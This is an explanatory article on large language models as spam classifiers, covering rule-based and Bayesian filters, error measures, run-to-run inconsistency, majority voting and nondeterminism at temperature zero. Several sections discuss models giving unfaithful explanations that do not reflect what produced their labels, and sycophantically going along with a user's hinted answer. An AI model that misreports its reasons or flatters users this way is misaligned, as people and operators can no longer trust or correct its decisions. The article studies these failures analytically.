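# Large language models as classifiers: contradictory answers, unfaithful explanations and spam filtering

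## How a language model labels an email, and why some filter developers object

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Almost any question can be written as text to continue, so people also use these models as classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set. Email filters have done this since the 1990s with much simpler methods, sorting mail into spam (unsolicited bulk mail) and ham (legitimate mail). When asked why a message is spam, ChatGPT also writes a fluent answer, but some developers of conventional filters think that answer has very little value.

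### An exchange on the SpamAssassin list

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that volunteers maintain under the Apache Software Foundation. In June 2024, a user wrote to the project's users' mailing list about a spam message that the filter had missed. The text looked to him like ChatGPT's work, so he had pasted it into ChatGPT and asked whether it looked like spam. He attached ChatGPT's analysis and asked whether anyone had worked on letting SpamAssassin use AI.

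Bill Cole replied that nobody can know exactly why a model produces any given statement. He wrote that ChatGPT can directly contradict itself within one paragraph. He could account for this only if ChatGPT, when asked whether a message is ham or spam, generates text that merely resembles an explanation and has no connection in meaning to the message. He contrasted this with SpamAssassin, where every scan produces a list of hits against documented rules that a person can analyse and understand.

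Cole helps to run the project. Apache SpamAssassin (2024) lists him on its Project Management Committee, which had 14 members that June according to the board minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *SpamAssassin* (2026). (Another subscriber answered him by asking a chatbot what Bill Cole would say about AI in SpamAssassin. The chatbot promoted him to sole maintainer and expected him to be enthusiastic.)

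Laid out as an argument, his reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model can assert things that flatly contradict each other within a single answer.
2. The only way to account for this is that the text it offers as an explanation has no real connection to the message.
3. **Therefore:** the explanation that comes with a spam verdict does not tell anyone why the model reached that verdict.

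Anyone with a set of transcripts can check how often models contradict themselves. It is much harder to check the inference from those contradictions to "no real connection", and "the only way" is a strong claim. A model might use the message for most of an answer and still get one sentence wrong.

Cole also objected that the public models had been trained on data their makers had no licence to use. He wrote that an Apache project could not include them for this reason and because there was no way to predict or repair their failures. He added that third parties were free to write a plugin. The licensing objection does not depend on the quality of the labels or explanations, and it would not apply to a model trained only on licensed text.

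Eckardt (2025), in *Use of AI to detect spam*, turned down a similar request for the filter ASSP, mainly because of the cost, which he put at several hundred thousand dollars a year for a medium-sized installation. He also asked how anyone would instantly correct a message that the system had learned wrongly, and what there was to gain when a well-kept ASSP already classified 99% or more of content correctly. Arruda (2025), who had made the request, replied that his own eight installations no longer came close to that accuracy, and that models running on his own machine had recognised spam that ASSP let through. Neither of them raised Cole's objection about explanations, which can only be judged by knowing how each type of filter arrives at a label.

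### SpamAssassin: a sum of rule scores

SpamAssassin checks each message against a long list of rules. Each matching rule adds a positive or negative score to a total, and SpamAssassin labels the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which the manual, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, describes as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. It advises internet providers to set a threshold such as 8.0 or 10.0, and anyone who insists on deleting spam automatically to delete only messages that score 15.0 or above.

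Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes a real spam message that an early version of the filter missed on a server with the threshold raised to 9.0. The message matched six rules. PLING_PLING, which tests for "!!!" in the subject line, added 0.650 points. MIME_HTML_ONLY added 0.320, and three more rules about the message's HTML added 0.100 each. BAYES_50, which means the built-in statistical filter had no clear result, added 0.001. The total was 1.271, shown as 1.3 in the message's header, so the message passed as ham.

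The administrator can see all of this and act on it. The advice is to count how often PLING_PLING matches in a collection of the site's own mail. If it matches 300 spam messages and 3 legitimate ones, its score should probably go up. Doubling the score would bring the message's total to only 1.921, far below 9.0, so the administrator would also teach the statistical filter that this message was spam and perhaps add a rule or two.

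Such a list shows which rules matched and how much each contributed to the total. It doesn't explain why three exclamation marks are worth 0.650 points, because no person chose that number. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, current versions get their scores from a perceptron, a very simple neural network, which adjusts all the scores together to reduce both missed spam and legitimate mail marked as spam. Version 2, the one in the example, used a genetic algorithm. Individual scores can look silly. For example, BAYES_80, which signals a fairly high probability of spam, may score more than BAYES_99, which signals near certainty. This happens because near-certain spam tends to match many other rules too, so the fitting process can lower the BAYES_99 score to protect legitimate mail and still catch the spam.

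Complaints about this are older than language models. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) objected that no one, including the filter's developer, knows what a SpamAssassin score means. Cole's contrast should therefore be slightly narrower than he stated it. The individual numbers may be opaque, but the listed points did produce the verdict, and anyone can add them up again.

### Naive Bayes: odds from word counts

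Graham's alternative was a naive Bayes filter, which learns from mail that someone has already sorted. For each class it multiplies two things: how common the class is, and how probable each of the message's words is within that class. It then picks the class with the larger product. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, write it, the chosen class is the c that maximises

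P(c) × P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c) × … × P(wₙ | c)

where w₁ to wₙ are the words. The method ignores word order. It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another once the class is known.

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" 0.99. As odds, these are about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1. If spam and ham start out equally likely and the words are independent evidence, the odds multiply, so a message containing both words has odds of about 3,200 to 1 (32.3 × 99), or a 99.97% probability of being spam. "Perl", the name of a programming language, had a probability of 0.01 because Graham wrote about programming and spammers did not. Adding it to the message divides the odds by 99 and brings the probability back down to 97%. The independence assumption is false for "sex" and "sexy", which tend to appear together, and it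 pushes the combined probabilities towards 0 or 1. Graham noticed that few messages ended up in the middle of the range.

This filter's reasons are also visible. Graham printed the fifteen words that determined one spam message's score, a spam probability of 0.90. "Madam" and "promotion" raised the score considerably, and "shortest" lowered it almost as much. "Enter" also raised it, with a spam probability of 0.91, because in his collection the word occurred mostly in unsubscribe instructions. The sender of this message had used it innocently, and Graham called it a genuine miss. He could tell that the filter had reached the right label partly for a bad reason, because the list contained the words it had actually used.

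SpamAssassin contains a filter of this family, which produces the BAYES scores above. Cole objects to language models in particular, not to statistical filtering in general. In a list message about unsolicited business mail, he recommended a well-trained Bayes database (Cole, 2025).

### Two ways to get a label from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe how it generates text in a loop. The model computes the probability of the next token given the prompt and everything it has already written, P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), draws a token from that distribution, and repeats. Nothing in this loop is specific to spam, so the label has to come from the next-token probabilities, usually in one of two ways.

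One way to get a label from a language model is to read its next-word probabilities directly. In an example from Stanford University teaching slides, the model is given the words *The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:* and the label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable as the next word. The same method works on email. Suppose a plumbing supplier sends a customer a genuine reminder with the subject "URGENT: INVOICE 4471 OVERDUE!!!", asking for payment by Friday through a link to the supplier's own site. The program puts the message in the prompt, ends it with "This email is", and compares the next-token probabilities of "spam" and "ham". If these are 0.62 and 0.21 (invented numbers), with the rest spread over other tokens, the program labels the reminder spam, which has about 75% of the two labels' combined probability. Some of the remaining probability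 may belong to "not", as in "not spam", which the comparison misses, so the wording of the prompt and the choice of label words both matter.

The other method is to let the model write a response and then extract the label from it. This works without access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not expose. Rspamd (2024) describes a plugin for another open-source filter that uses this method. The plugin sends GPT the email's displayed text, subject, displayed sender and some details of its links. It requests a spam probability in JSON, a structured format, because free prose is too hard for a program to parse reliably. The filter then combines the result with its other evidence. The plugin is off by default.

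A probability that a model writes into such a field differs from the token probabilities in the invoice example. The model generates "0.9" as it does any other text, and it may have given "0.9" a probability of 0.4 and "0.8" a probability of 0.3. Whether the written figure can be trusted depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the label is right. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten messages that get a 0.9 will be spam.

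The program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the result. In the standard scheme, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For the invoice, counting only the two label words, a temperature of 1 gives "spam" about three times in four. At 0.5, the ratio of 0.62 to 0.21 is squared, and "spam" comes up about nine times in ten. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the label can vary only if the probabilities do.

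### Reason first or label first

The prompt can also ask for an explanation, and then the order matters, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. When the label comes first, the model produces the label from the message, then produces the explanation from both the message and the label. The explanation therefore cannot have influenced the label.

In *chatgtp and spam*, a thread among users of the mail server SmarterMail, an email's headers listed rule results such as 0.5 points for a subject line in capitals. ChatGPT, shown the email, gave it a spam score of 60 out of 100, then wrote a "Detailed Analysis" that assigned points item by item, starting with 10 for a suspicious origin. This looks like a SpamAssassin report, but SpamAssassin adds up the points to get the total, whereas ChatGPT gave the score before writing any of the items. The items might still describe what pushed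 the score to 60, just as a person can honestly explain a decision after making it. But the way the text was generated doesn't guarantee this, and readers who see an itemised list may assume that the score came from adding up the points.

Asking for the reason first changes the dependence. The model writes its reasoning, usually known as a chain of thought, and the label then depends on the message and on that reasoning together. Over many runs the probability of a label y for a message x is a sum over every piece of reasoning r that the model might write:

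P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Now the reasoning can influence the label, but it doesn't have to. If the capitals and exclamation marks in the invoice make "spam" overwhelmingly likely whatever the model writes beforehand, then P(y | x, r) hardly changes with r, and the reasoning has little effect on the label. The sum also shows a new way for chance to affect the label. At any temperature above zero, the model may happen to write an early sentence about the urgent tone, which could push the label towards "spam", or about the supplier's own web address, which could push it away.

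### Terms for errors, consistency and reasons

The supplier's invoice can carry the rest of the vocabulary. It is ham, whatever a filter makes of it. A confusion matrix is the table that sets a filter's labels against the true ones, and Rspamd published the counts for one from a test of its Bayes filter:

| | Really spam | Really ham |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled spam** | 735 (true positives) | 22 (false positives) |
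| **Labelled ham** | 49 (false negatives) | 1,717 (true negatives) |

If the filter labels the genuine invoice as spam, the invoice counts among the 22 legitimate messages labeled spam; otherwise it counts among the 1,717 labeled ham. A forged copy that reached the inbox would count among the 49 spam messages labeled ham. The table leaves out another 54 test messages that the filter did not label.

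The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter wrongly labels spam, here 22 out of 1,739, or 1.3%. For the supplier, it is the risk that a message never reaches the customer. Precision is the share of messages labelled spam that really are spam, here 735 out of 757, or 97%. For the customer, it is the chance that a message in the spam folder belongs there, and the real invoice lowers it if the filter puts it in that folder. Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, here 735 out of 784, or 94%. It depends on how the filter labels the forged copy of the invoice, but not on how it labels the real one.

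When comparing tests, it is easy to forget that precision, unlike the false positive rate, depends on the mix of mail. If the same filter ran on 1,000 messages of which only 100 were spam, it would catch about 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 900, so its precision would fall to 89%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be even more misleading. Jurafsky and Martin advise against it when one class is much larger than the other. If 95% of mail is spam, a filter that labels everything spam is 95% accurate but wrongly flags every legitimate message.

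Graham estimated that for most users, losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam message. He added that the danger of losing one grows as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that rarely contains legitimate mail.

None of these measures shows whether a filter's answers are consistent. Run-to-run consistency is how often the same message and prompt get the same label when run again. A filter is inconsistent in this sense if it labels an unchanged invoice spam on Monday and ham on Tuesday. Paraphrase consistency is how often inputs or prompts with the same meaning but different wording get the same label. A filter lacks it if "URGENT: INVOICE 4471 OVERDUE!!!" goes to spam and "Reminder: invoice 4471 is past due" does not, or if the label changes when the prompt asks "Is this junk mail?" instead of "Is this spam?". Consistency within a single answer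 means that no two statements in it contradict each other. A reply that labels the invoice spam and then describes it as a legitimate request from a known supplier is inconsistent in this way. Cole complained about this last kind of inconsistency, but a filter can avoid it and still label the same message differently from one day to the next.

A consistent filter can still be wrong. A filter that sends the invoice to spam every time, however the supplier words it, scores perfectly on all three.

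A self-explanation is the reason a model generates for its own label. Its plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, and its faithfulness is how far it reflects what really produced the decision. Suppose the model labels the invoice spam and generates the explanation that the message pressures the reader with a payment deadline. Most people would find that plausible. To test whether it is faithful, someone can write a counterfactual, an edited version of the message made to see whether the edit changes the label. If the model still labels the invoice spam without its deadline, but labels it ham without its capitals and exclamation marks, the explanation was unfaithful. SpamAssassin's reports tend to be faithful but implausible. A user who finds BAYES_80 scoring more than BAYES_99 may well take it for a bug, but the filter did add up those numbers to reach its decision.

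## What inconsistency and unfaithfulness imply in theory

If a filter gives the same message two different labels, one of them is wrong, so we can count at least one error without knowing which label is correct.

### The disagreement bound

Suppose a filter labels the same 1,000 messages twice and the two runs differ on 60 of them. Every message is either spam or ham, so exactly one run is wrong on each of those 60. The two runs together contain at least 60 errors in 2,000 labels, an average error rate of at least 3%.

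In general, let d be the share of messages on which the runs differ and b the share on which both are wrong. Then

average error rate = d/2 + b

and since b cannot be negative, the average is at least d/2. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, proved the same thing for pairs of separately trained networks: their disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

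The bound doesn't show how the errors divide between the two runs. One run could have made all 60 and the other none. But if both runs use the same model, prompt and temperature, they differ only by chance, so they have the same expected error rate.

Two different labels for the same message contradict each other only if they answer the same question. People disagree about whether an unwanted newsletter is spam, but whichever definition an operator picks, the newsletter cannot be both spam and ham. If one prompt is about spam and another is about "mail the recipient would not want", the labels can differ and both be right.

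A classifier can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that labels everything spam always gives the same answer, but it flags every legitimate message. Its errors are all in b, which repetition cannot reveal. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this asymmetry for two experts who take a test that has no answer key. They cannot both have full marks if they disagree, but if they agree on everything, they could both have full marks or both have zero.

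The accuracy of two classifiers doesn't determine how consistent their answers are with each other. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), a classifier that is 90% accurate and one that is 91% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives some idea of how much error a consistency check can miss. Chen and Li built 1,000 small artificial problems whose exact probabilities they could calculate, and put each problem to four systems in two equivalent forms. In one problem, where the true probability was about 0.694, a decision service called Jev answered 0.84 to one form and 0.97 to the other. The average error of two probability answers must be at least half the gap between them, which here is 0.065, but the actual average error was about 0.21. Across the four systems, disagreement accounted for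 only 11% to 52% of the average error.

Choosing between Jev and Kev, an open-weight model, on consistency would also have meant choosing the less accurate system. Kev's paired answers differed by only 0.063 on average and Jev's by 0.194, but Kev's average error was 0.294 and Jev's was 0.186.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy for varying labels is to run the model three times and take the majority. Let p be the chance that one run labels a particular message correctly, and suppose the runs are independent. The majority is right if all three runs are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

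3p² − 2p³

Voting raises the chance of a correct label to 0.896 when p is 0.8, but lowers it to 0.352 when p is 0.4. Compared with a single run, voting changes the chance by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive only when p is above one half. In the earlier example, the model labelled the plumbing supplier's genuine invoice spam three times in four, so p is 0.25. A vote cuts the invoice's chance of reaching the inbox to about 0.16.

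The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, for jurors rather than runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if each voter is independently right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as voters are added. The convergence is fast. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for human voters, shows that the majority's chance of error is at most exp(−2K(½ − δ)²) for K runs that each err with probability at most δ. With 25 runs and a 20% error rate, this bound is about 1%. The paper presents it as an idealised case, because the errors in its own setting are systematic and extra runs cannot remove them.

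The value of p varies from message to message, so putting a model's overall accuracy into the formula can give the wrong prediction. Suppose a model classifies each message in 80% of the mail correctly nine times in ten, and each of the rest correctly only one time in ten. Its overall accuracy is 74%, for which the formula predicts 83% after a three-way vote. The actual figure is 78%, because voting raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easy messages but lowers it to 2.8% on the hard ones. More votes would bring overall accuracy closer to 80% but never past it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as votes accumulate, the majority's error rate tends to the share of cases on which a single vote is more likely wrong than right.

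For any given message, the separate runs in this example are independent. Their errors still coincide, because the runs share the message, the prompt and the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar tension for human voters. Holding more of their shared circumstances fixed makes independence more believable, but some of those circumstances will be misleading, and in those cases each voter is probably wrong. Panels of different models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine models was 72% accurate, whereas independence predicted about 94%.

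Voting can also make errors harder to notice. On messages where p is 0.1, two single runs differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), while two three-run majorities differ only about 5% of the time. But voting raises the error rate on these messages from 90% to 97%, so an operator who tracked only disagreement would think the filter had improved when it had become less accurate.

### Right labels, wrong reasons

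A stated reason can fail separately from the label. Suppose a forger copies the supplier's invoice, capitals and exclamation marks included, and changes the link so that it leads to the forger's site. A model could then produce any of these four answers:

| | Faithful reason | Unfaithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | The forged invoice gets "spam" because of its link. The stated reason is the link. | The forged invoice gets "spam" because of its capitals. The stated reason is the link. |
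| **Wrong label** | The genuine invoice gets "spam" because of its capitals. The stated reason is the capitals. | The genuine invoice gets "spam" because of its capitals. The stated reason is the payment deadline. |

A label can be accurate or inaccurate, and the reason given for it can be faithful or unfaithful. All four combinations are possible, so neither an accurate label nor a faithful reason implies the other. The two might still tend to occur together in practice, and it would take experiments to find out.

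The top row is the difficult case for an operator because the two answers about the forged invoice can be identical word for word, and an accuracy test marks both as correct. Reading the explanation more carefully doesn't help, because the link really is suspicious. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) worry in *From Plausible to Actionable* about convincing explanations that hide what influenced a prediction, and cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

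### What a faithful reason would add

Even when a label is right, its cause matters, because a model that relies on the wrong feature may fail when the mail changes. A model that relies on capitals is using a shortcut, a feature that is associated with spam in the test mail but does not make a message spam. If most subject lines in capitals in the test collection are spam, the shortcut produces accurate labels, and the accuracy figure does not reveal the problem. A faithful explanation could reveal the shortcut at the first message.

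A faithful explanation would also let someone predict how the filter will treat new kinds of mail. An administrator who knows that capitals are the cause can expect the filter to send the genuine invoice to spam and let through a forged one in lower case. An administrator who believes the explanation about the link will expect the filter to let the genuine invoice through and catch the forged one.

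Corrections also depend on knowing the real cause. If the stated reason for blocking the genuine invoice is the payment deadline, but the deadline didn't cause the label, the supplier may remove the deadline and the next invoice will still go to spam. Appeals have a similar problem. If the stated reason is a link to a strange site, the supplier can prove that it owns the site and get the message released. But if the link didn't cause the label, the successful appeal won't keep next month's invoice out of spam.

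Herrewijnen and colleagues also see explanations as useful for auditing, debugging and contesting decisions, but argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They add that even a faithful explanation may be too technical to act on. A SpamAssassin report that lists BAYES_99 is one example, since it is true but doesn't tell the supplier what to change.

Their other suggestion is to treat a model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, whatever produced the label. This seems right for some purposes. The claim that a link leads to an unfamiliar site is true or false regardless of why the model labelled the message spam, and the customer can check it by looking at the address. An unfaithful reason can therefore help someone judge the message, though it doesn't help them judge the filter.

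### Does contradiction show that the reasons are detached?

Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so if 5% of answers contain a contradiction, at least 5% contain a falsehood. Cole, who helps run SpamAssassin, argued that the only possible explanation for ChatGPT's self-contradictions is that its reasons have no connection in meaning to the message, but several other things could cause them.

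A message may contain evidence for both labels. The genuine invoice has a subject line in capitals and a deadline, but it also has a link to the supplier's own site. Suppose the model happens to sample the label "spam" and then generates an explanation from both the message and the label. If the explanation mentions that the link is genuine, it counts against the label because it reflects what is in the message.

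Chance can also make an answer contradict itself. At any temperature above zero, the model can pick an unlikely word that commits a sentence to a claim the rest of the answer doesn't support. Or it may misread a single detail, such as a "not", and handle everything else correctly. The wording of the question may contribute too. Asking whether a message looks like spam hints at an answer, and a model could go along with the hint in its first sentence and describe the message accurately in the next. Herrewijnen and colleagues count sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, among the sources of misleading explanations.

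Unfaithful explanations can still be consistent. If a model attached the same paragraph about urgency and suspicious links to every email, its explanations would not contradict each other, but they would not be based on the emails either.

So a contradiction may be some evidence that an explanation is detached, but how much depends on how often detached and connected explanations contradict themselves. If detached ones did so 10% of the time and connected ones 5% (invented figures), one contradiction would only double the odds that the explanation is detached.

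Cole's wording also conflates a reason's connection to the message with its connection to the label. An explanation that mentions invoice 4471 and the Friday deadline is clearly about the message, but those details may not be why the model chose "spam". His practical conclusion, that the explanation doesn't show why the model chose the label, requires only that the reason be unconnected to the label. This conclusion could well be true, even though contradictions are a poor argument for it. The order of generation is a better argument, at least for answers that begin with the label, because a reason written after the label cannot have produced it.

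### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

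In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the average frequency of the target answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. These reasons are coherent and concern the right object, but they leave out something that influenced the answer, so people, at least, can give unfaithful explanations without contradicting themselves.

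Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behavior by judging what would be a plausible cause. On this account, their explanations are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If language models absorb the same ideas about plausible causes from human writing, their explanations might fail in the same cases. A model might say it flagged an email because of a payment deadline, whether or not the deadline affected its answer, much as a person might say they named a detergent because the brand is famous.

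The study has critics, and it lists some weaknesses of its own. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests people's knowledge of what caused a decision, which differs from their ability to observe themselves deciding. People may still have that ability, but the objection matters little for a spam filter, because the operator wants to know what caused the label.

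### How often people mislabel spam

People have long cited 99.84% as the accuracy of a human sorting spam. jmason.ie's *The ‘humans are 99.84% accurate’ figure* (2004) traced the number to Bill Yerazunis, author of the CRM114 filter, who sorted 1,900 messages twice and found three differences. The figure therefore measures how consistent he was between the two runs. By the disagreement bound, his average error rate was at least 0.08%, but the figure sets no upper limit on that rate.

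Better evidence comes from SpamOrHam, a website where volunteers voted on whether messages from a public test collection were spam. The collection already had reference labels from the organisers of TREC, a series of evaluations of text-search and filtering systems. Graham-Cumming (2006), who ran the site, reported in *SpamOrHam* that many voters took a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one, while others marked genuine marketing email from US Airways as spam. He estimated that people classify around 98% of messages correctly. Of the 81,013 messages with votes, 1,618 (2%) had votes from several people and an overall result that contradicted the reference label. That count misses mistakes that other voters cancelled out.

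In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) drew two individual votes at random for each of 80,476 messages. The two votes differed on 8,113 messages, or 10%. At least one vote is wrong whenever two differ, so the average error rate must be at least 5%. Cormack and Kołcz estimated the random error at 5.2%, but this estimate treats the majority opinion of all possible voters as the truth, so it excludes any mistake that most people share. Each set of votes had an error rate of 6.9% when measured against the TREC labels. Other studies they cite report human error rates of 3% to 7%.

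A language model that mislabelled 5% of mail would therefore have an error rate similar to the human volunteers', but the comparison has limits. The volunteers were reading strangers' mail and could not know who had ordered what from whom. This may matter less than it seems, since Cormack and Kołcz found signs of similar random error in a collection labelled by the recipients themselves. People also tend to make different mistakes, each affecting one mailbox, whereas a model's systematic error recurs in every mailbox it serves and a spammer who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly. Human accuracy is also too low a benchmark, because the best conventional filters had lower error rates than the volunteers, even when trained on the volunteers' own labels.

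The comparison with people fails for a different reason when it is applied to explanations. Nobody can make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again with the pairs rearranged, but anyone can give a model an edited copy of an email in a fresh session and see whether the label changes. Unfaithful reasons should therefore be easier to catch in a model than in a person. Cole was also comparing ChatGPT with a filter that prints the scores it added up, not with a person. The fact that people misreport their reasons doesn't make a language model's explanations any more like the filter's.

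## Experiments that repeat or reword the same question

The simplest way to test a language model's consistency is to send it the same input several times and count how often the answer changes. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) did this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* and found that answers changed even when every setting was chosen to prevent it.

### Ten identical runs

Atil's team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3 on eight multiple-choice tasks, including college mathematics and working out whether a set of directions leads back to its starting point. The team set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed (the number a program uses to generate its random choices) and ran each model on each task ten times. On some tasks, a model's best run was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than its worst.

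The study defines two agreement rates. TARr@10, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the share of questions for which all ten responses are identical, character for character. TARa@10 is the share for which the answers extracted from all ten responses match, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreeing. TARa@10 is more relevant for a spam filter, which acts on the label, although a change in format can still break the program that extracts the label.

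GPT-4o's results, from prompts that included a few solved examples, show how far apart the two rates can be:

| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spotting a humorous edit of a title | 0.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

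GPT-4o changed its answer to only one of the 250 questions about directions, but to half of the 100 mathematics questions. A single figure for its consistency would therefore mean very little without stating the task.

When the prompt included solved examples, answers tended to be more stable where the model was more accurate and where its responses were shorter. The link with length is mildly encouraging for a filter that asks the model for one word, "spam" or "ham". But it is only a correlation, and hard questions may produce both long responses and unstable answers.

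Small instabilities also add up when a system makes several decisions in a row. Atil and colleagues give the example of four classifiers, each stable 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chain is stable only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Outside companies hosted all the models in the main experiment. When the team ran the smaller Llama 3 model on its own machines, without the optimisations that commercial services use for speed, the outputs were the same every time. So the model alone doesn't explain the variation.

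### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the output can change only if the model's probabilities change. They vary slightly from run to run for reasons unrelated to the message.

The inconsistency starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and many language models run in a compact format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to 1.0. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,000 and round 1,008 to 1,010.

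A model performs huge numbers of additions for every token, so it matters whether their order is fixed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why it usually isn't. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. If the batch is too small to keep every core busy, the software may split one list among several cores and then add their subtotals, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. The plumbing supplier's invoice could therefore get slightly different probabilities at noon and at 3 a.m., even though its text is never mixed with anyone else's.

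A popular alternative explanation is that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues gave a version of it in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), a study presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Thinking Machines quotes this version and argues that it misses the real cause. In its own test, it repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. A server given exactly the same set of requests would also produce the same outputs. The two accounts agree about rounding, and Yuan's team varied batch size, among other things.

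A tiny change in the probabilities matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan's examples, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, so the program picked "know". In another run, the model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the program picked "have". The two responses could diverge from that point.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often a model's responses change with the hardware and batch size. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of thought. On a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its responses diverged at some point across the set-ups in the BF16 number format, compared with 2.2% in FP32, which has much higher precision.

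Most of that divergence had little effect on the model's overall score. Its accuracy on those problems had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the 12 set-ups. On AIME'24, a harder mathematics test, the standard deviation was 9 points, or about three of the test's 30 answers, but it was zero in FP32.

For a filter, the effect of rounding should depend on whether the model writes the label before or after its reasoning. In the invoice example, "spam" had a probability of 0.62 and "ham" 0.21. If the model writes the label first, rounding is very unlikely to close a gap that wide, and only messages near the borderline should change label. If the model reasons first, there are many more places where rounding could tip a near-tie and change the text that follows. Yuan's team found that near-ties were especially common in models that write long reasoning.

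FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so many services are unlikely to adopt it for this purpose alone. Other fixes need fewer resources, but some are partial. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes one that brings outputs at different precisions closer together without guaranteeing that they are identical. An operator may therefore be unable to reproduce a decision exactly, for instance after a supplier complains about a blocked invoice.

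### Repeated labels for emails and therapy questions

Most people who paste a suspicious email into a chatbot don't set the temperature. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) gave the public versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same 2,000 human-written emails, some legitimate and some suspicious, with the same prompts in six runs.

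ChatGPT accepted every email, but its scores and categories varied widely across runs. Copilot processed fewer emails but was reliable and accurate on those. Gemini often returned partial or malformed output.

Copilot's good result is hard to compare with ChatGPT's because Copilot left some messages unlabelled. If those were the difficult ones, ChatGPT might have looked just as reliable on the rest. A missing label is also a failure, since a filter has to do something with every message. Delivering unlabelled mail lets spam through, while holding it back may delay a supplier's invoice. Bartell concluded that public models vary widely in how reliably they detect phishing.

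Raw agreement between runs can be flattering when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a program ignores its input and labels mail ham 95% of the time at random. Two of its runs will agree on 90.5% of messages (0.95² + 0.05²). Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several sets of labels, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

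The random program would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used kappa on a task that is much more subjective than spam. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label any of ten patterns of biased thinking, such as drawing a broad conclusion from one bad experience, in 2,530 messages that people had written to therapists. Each model labelled each message five times with each of two prompts. The temperature was either 0.5 or 0.7, which deliberately added randomness.

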